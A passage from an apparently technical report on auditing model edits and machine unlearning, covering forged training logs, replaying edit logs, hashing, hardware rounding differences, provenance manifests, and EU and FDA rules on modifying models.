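An auditor who receives only the repaired weights can't confirm that edit 2 is gone, because different edit histories can produce the same matrix. In the example with two overlapping keys, solving for both edits together gave W = (1, −2). A single edit with the key (1, −2) and the target 5 gives the same matrix when W starts at zero.

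*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary training has the same problem. If a company has to make a model forget one person's data, the most thorough way is to retrain the model without it. As evidence, the company could submit a training log of the saved weights at each step and the batch of examples that led to the next step. An inspector would repeat each step and accept the log if the results were close enough.

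A dishonest company can forge this log without retraining anything. For each batch that contains the person's data, it draws many other batches that don't, computes the weight change each would have caused, and puts the closest match in the log. The saved weights stay the same. This works because a training step averages over its batch, and averages of large batches are all similar. If σ² measures how much the changes from single examples vary, the average over b examples differs from the overall mean by ε or more with a probability of at most

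σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10 percent for batches of 1,000 and 1 percent for batches of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues forged single steps with errors of about 0.000001, using batches of 1,000 on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a company cannot prove it removed somebody's data by showing either the final weights or a sequence of saved weights. An auditor can check only the claim that the company followed a particular procedure designed for outside inspection.

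The forgeries are easier to catch than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the results vary when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who sets a strict enough limit on error would reject them. They also found that many invented batches could in theory match a step exactly, but finding one made of valid data, such as images with permitted pixel values, may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the set of data able to forge a given step shrinks rapidly as the permitted error falls.

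These replies weaken the known attacks, but the weights alone are still not sufficient evidence. An inspector also needs the log and has to repeat the computation.

An edit log is probably harder to forge than a training log. Each entry in a series of single edits contains one request, so a forger has no large average to imitate, and the auditor can recompute the key from the subject's name. The forger would have to find real requests that produce the same weights. The most promising candidates would be disguised copies of the hidden edit, such as one that makes Streeting "head of the UK government", and an auditor who reads the log would notice them.

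### What a replay could prove

To check the removal, the auditor starts from the base model and applies edits 1, 4, 6 and 7 with the settings in the log. If the result is identical to the weights in service, the model is in the state that exact removal requires, whether the operator reached it by subtraction, by solving again or by rebuilding the model. The log must record whether replaced edits such as edit 1 are still part of the calculation, because leaving edit 1 out of the replay could give different weights.

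Replaying edits takes much less compute than repeating a model's training. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for AlphaEdit, an auditor could replay 10,000 edits within a day.

A successful replay shows only that the listed edits produce these weights. An operator who wanted to hide the mistake could remove edits 2, 3 and 5 from the log, and the replay would still match. The auditor can detect this by regularly collecting a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the file. If the operator later deletes an old entry, the hash of that part of the log no longer matches the one the auditor holds. The hash protects entries only from the time the auditor collects it, and it can't show that every entry was true when it was written.

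The auditor also has to confirm that the inspected weights are the deployed ones, because an operator could pass the audit with one set of weights and run another.

### Getting the same weights twice

Even an honest replay can produce slightly different weights because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Different types of graphics processor can split up long sums in different ways, and so give different results for the same calculation.

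*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gets around this by having both parties calculate with more digits than they need and regularly round the results. This removes most differences between the two, but not those near a rounding boundary. If one processor gets 2.499 and another 2.501, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The first party therefore logs that it rounded down, and the second rounds down too.

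Copying every decision would create new errors. If the first party gets 1.999 and the second gets 2.001, the first rounds up to 2, and the second would copy that choice and round up to 3. The first party therefore logs its choice only when a result is far enough from the nearest rounded value.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of graphics processor. They trained an image model with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The models in most editing experiments are at least ten times larger, so the method still needs testing at that scale.

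The same work includes a way to settle disputes. Each party hashes every saved version of the model, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. If the final hashes differ, the parties search for the first version on which they disagree, halving the range each time. For 10,000 edits, this takes about 14 comparisons, after which a judge repeats only one edit.

If an exact match is impossible, the auditor has to allow a tolerance smaller than the effect of any edit that might be hidden. If honest reruns differ by up to 0.001 in a layer's weights and the smallest edit changes them by 0.5, a tolerance of 0.01 is safe. With a tolerance of 1, a model that still contained the edit could pass. The tolerance also has to cover rounding differences that accumulate over sequential edits, a problem that batch-equivalent editing largely avoids.

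Cryptography could make the replay unnecessary. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a scheme that lets a company prove it trained its updated model on the updated dataset, without revealing either. Such proofs are still slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model on 16 examples. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) also covers secure hardware that certifies which computation it performed, but an attacker who extracts the hardware's secret key can forge certificates.

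### Changed settings and unlogged changes

A replay also fails if the software around the model has changed. With ROME, for example, a tokenizer that splits the subject's name differently produces a different key. Adding or removing the special marker at the start of the input can also change the key. The operator should therefore save copies of the tokenizer and editing software, not just their version numbers, in case those versions can no longer be downloaded.

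External edits are sensitive to such changes even without a replay. Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that an adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, but that no dependency file records this requirement and no software enforces it. Similarly, the checksums in Bochkov's store confirm that a file is unchanged, but if somebody replaces the component that encodes the documents, the operator has to test again whether the model can use the old entries.

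Fine-tuning, compression and emergency repairs may change a model without being recorded in the edit log. An operator can detect such changes if each entry contains a hash of the weights before and after the edit. For example, if the hash after edit 3 differs from the hash before edit 4, somebody changed the model in between. The hashes don't show what the change was, and the operator can't replay the log past the gap without finding the missing step or having saved the weights after it.

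An operator who rents a model from another company may not be able to check its weights. Cesarano and Monperrus cite tests in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent within three months. Users had no public list of changes and no way to select the earlier version. Such an operator can log only their own edits, prompts and test results, and can repeat the tests regularly to notice when the model has changed.

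### What developers record today

Some developers keep detailed records of training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on adapting DeepSeek-V4 models to planning and scheduling problems, describes a system with five stages: further pretraining, fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. As soon as each stage finishes, the software writes a manifest, a structured file with the actual file locations, settings and links to earlier stages. It saves one copy beside the output and another in a central registry. The manifest identifies the model, so the team can serve several versions under one public name without confusing them.

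The system also grades the evidence for each link between stages. A link is exact if the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest, weaker if only the file locations match, and otherwise missing. An edit log could use the same grades for old edits reconstructed from emails or saved files. The link from a test result to the deployed model is optional, and without it the team can't automatically trace a score to particular weights. The manifests also contain mostly technical details, while an edit log needs the reason for each change and the name of the person who approved it.

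Model registries such as Hugging Face Hub and MLflow store successive versions of a model. With a hash from a registry, a user can confirm that a downloaded file is intact, but as Cesarano and Monperrus emphasise, the hash contains no information about how the file was made.

Records in public registries are often incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. For 52.7 percent, the uploader had not declared how they made the model from its parent, for example by fine-tuning, merging or compression. The researchers trained a classifier to fill in the missing methods from configuration files and tags, then traced how models descended from one another. The completed data contained 155 patterns, such as fine-tuning followed by compression, and 86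 did not appear in the declared data.

Some of those 86 patterns may not exist, because the classifier was wrong about 17 percent of the time and one wrong label can create a pattern that nobody used. If errors are independent, both labels in a two-step chain are right only about 69 percent of the time. The finding that more than half of the models lack a declared method is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

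Many users of models don't record the version either. A fixed name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the same release, but the provider can redirect an alias such as "gpt-4o" to a newer one. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found that 72 of 200 open-source systems used names that didn't fix the version. A manual check of 23 of these detections confirmed 22. Every edit to a model creates a new version, so a test result is hard to interpret unless the exact version is recorded with it.

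None of these surveys shows whether any developer applies weight edits to models in public use. Ajibode and colleagues sort models by seven methods of reuse, and Cesarano and Monperrus list the common ways of changing a model, but neither list includes model editing. An edited model in a public registry might therefore be labeled "fine-tuned" or have no label.

### What regulators would ask for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs cover the system's operation, so they would not replace an edit log. The Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes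 its intended purpose. If a provider described its editing procedure and limits in advance, it would be easier to argue that routine factual edits are not substantial modifications. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A plan for model edits would have to specify which kinds of facts the manufacturer may change, which tests each edit must pass and what happens if an edit fails. Correcting a drug dose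 might fall within the plan, but an edit that gave the device a new medical purpose would need a separate review.
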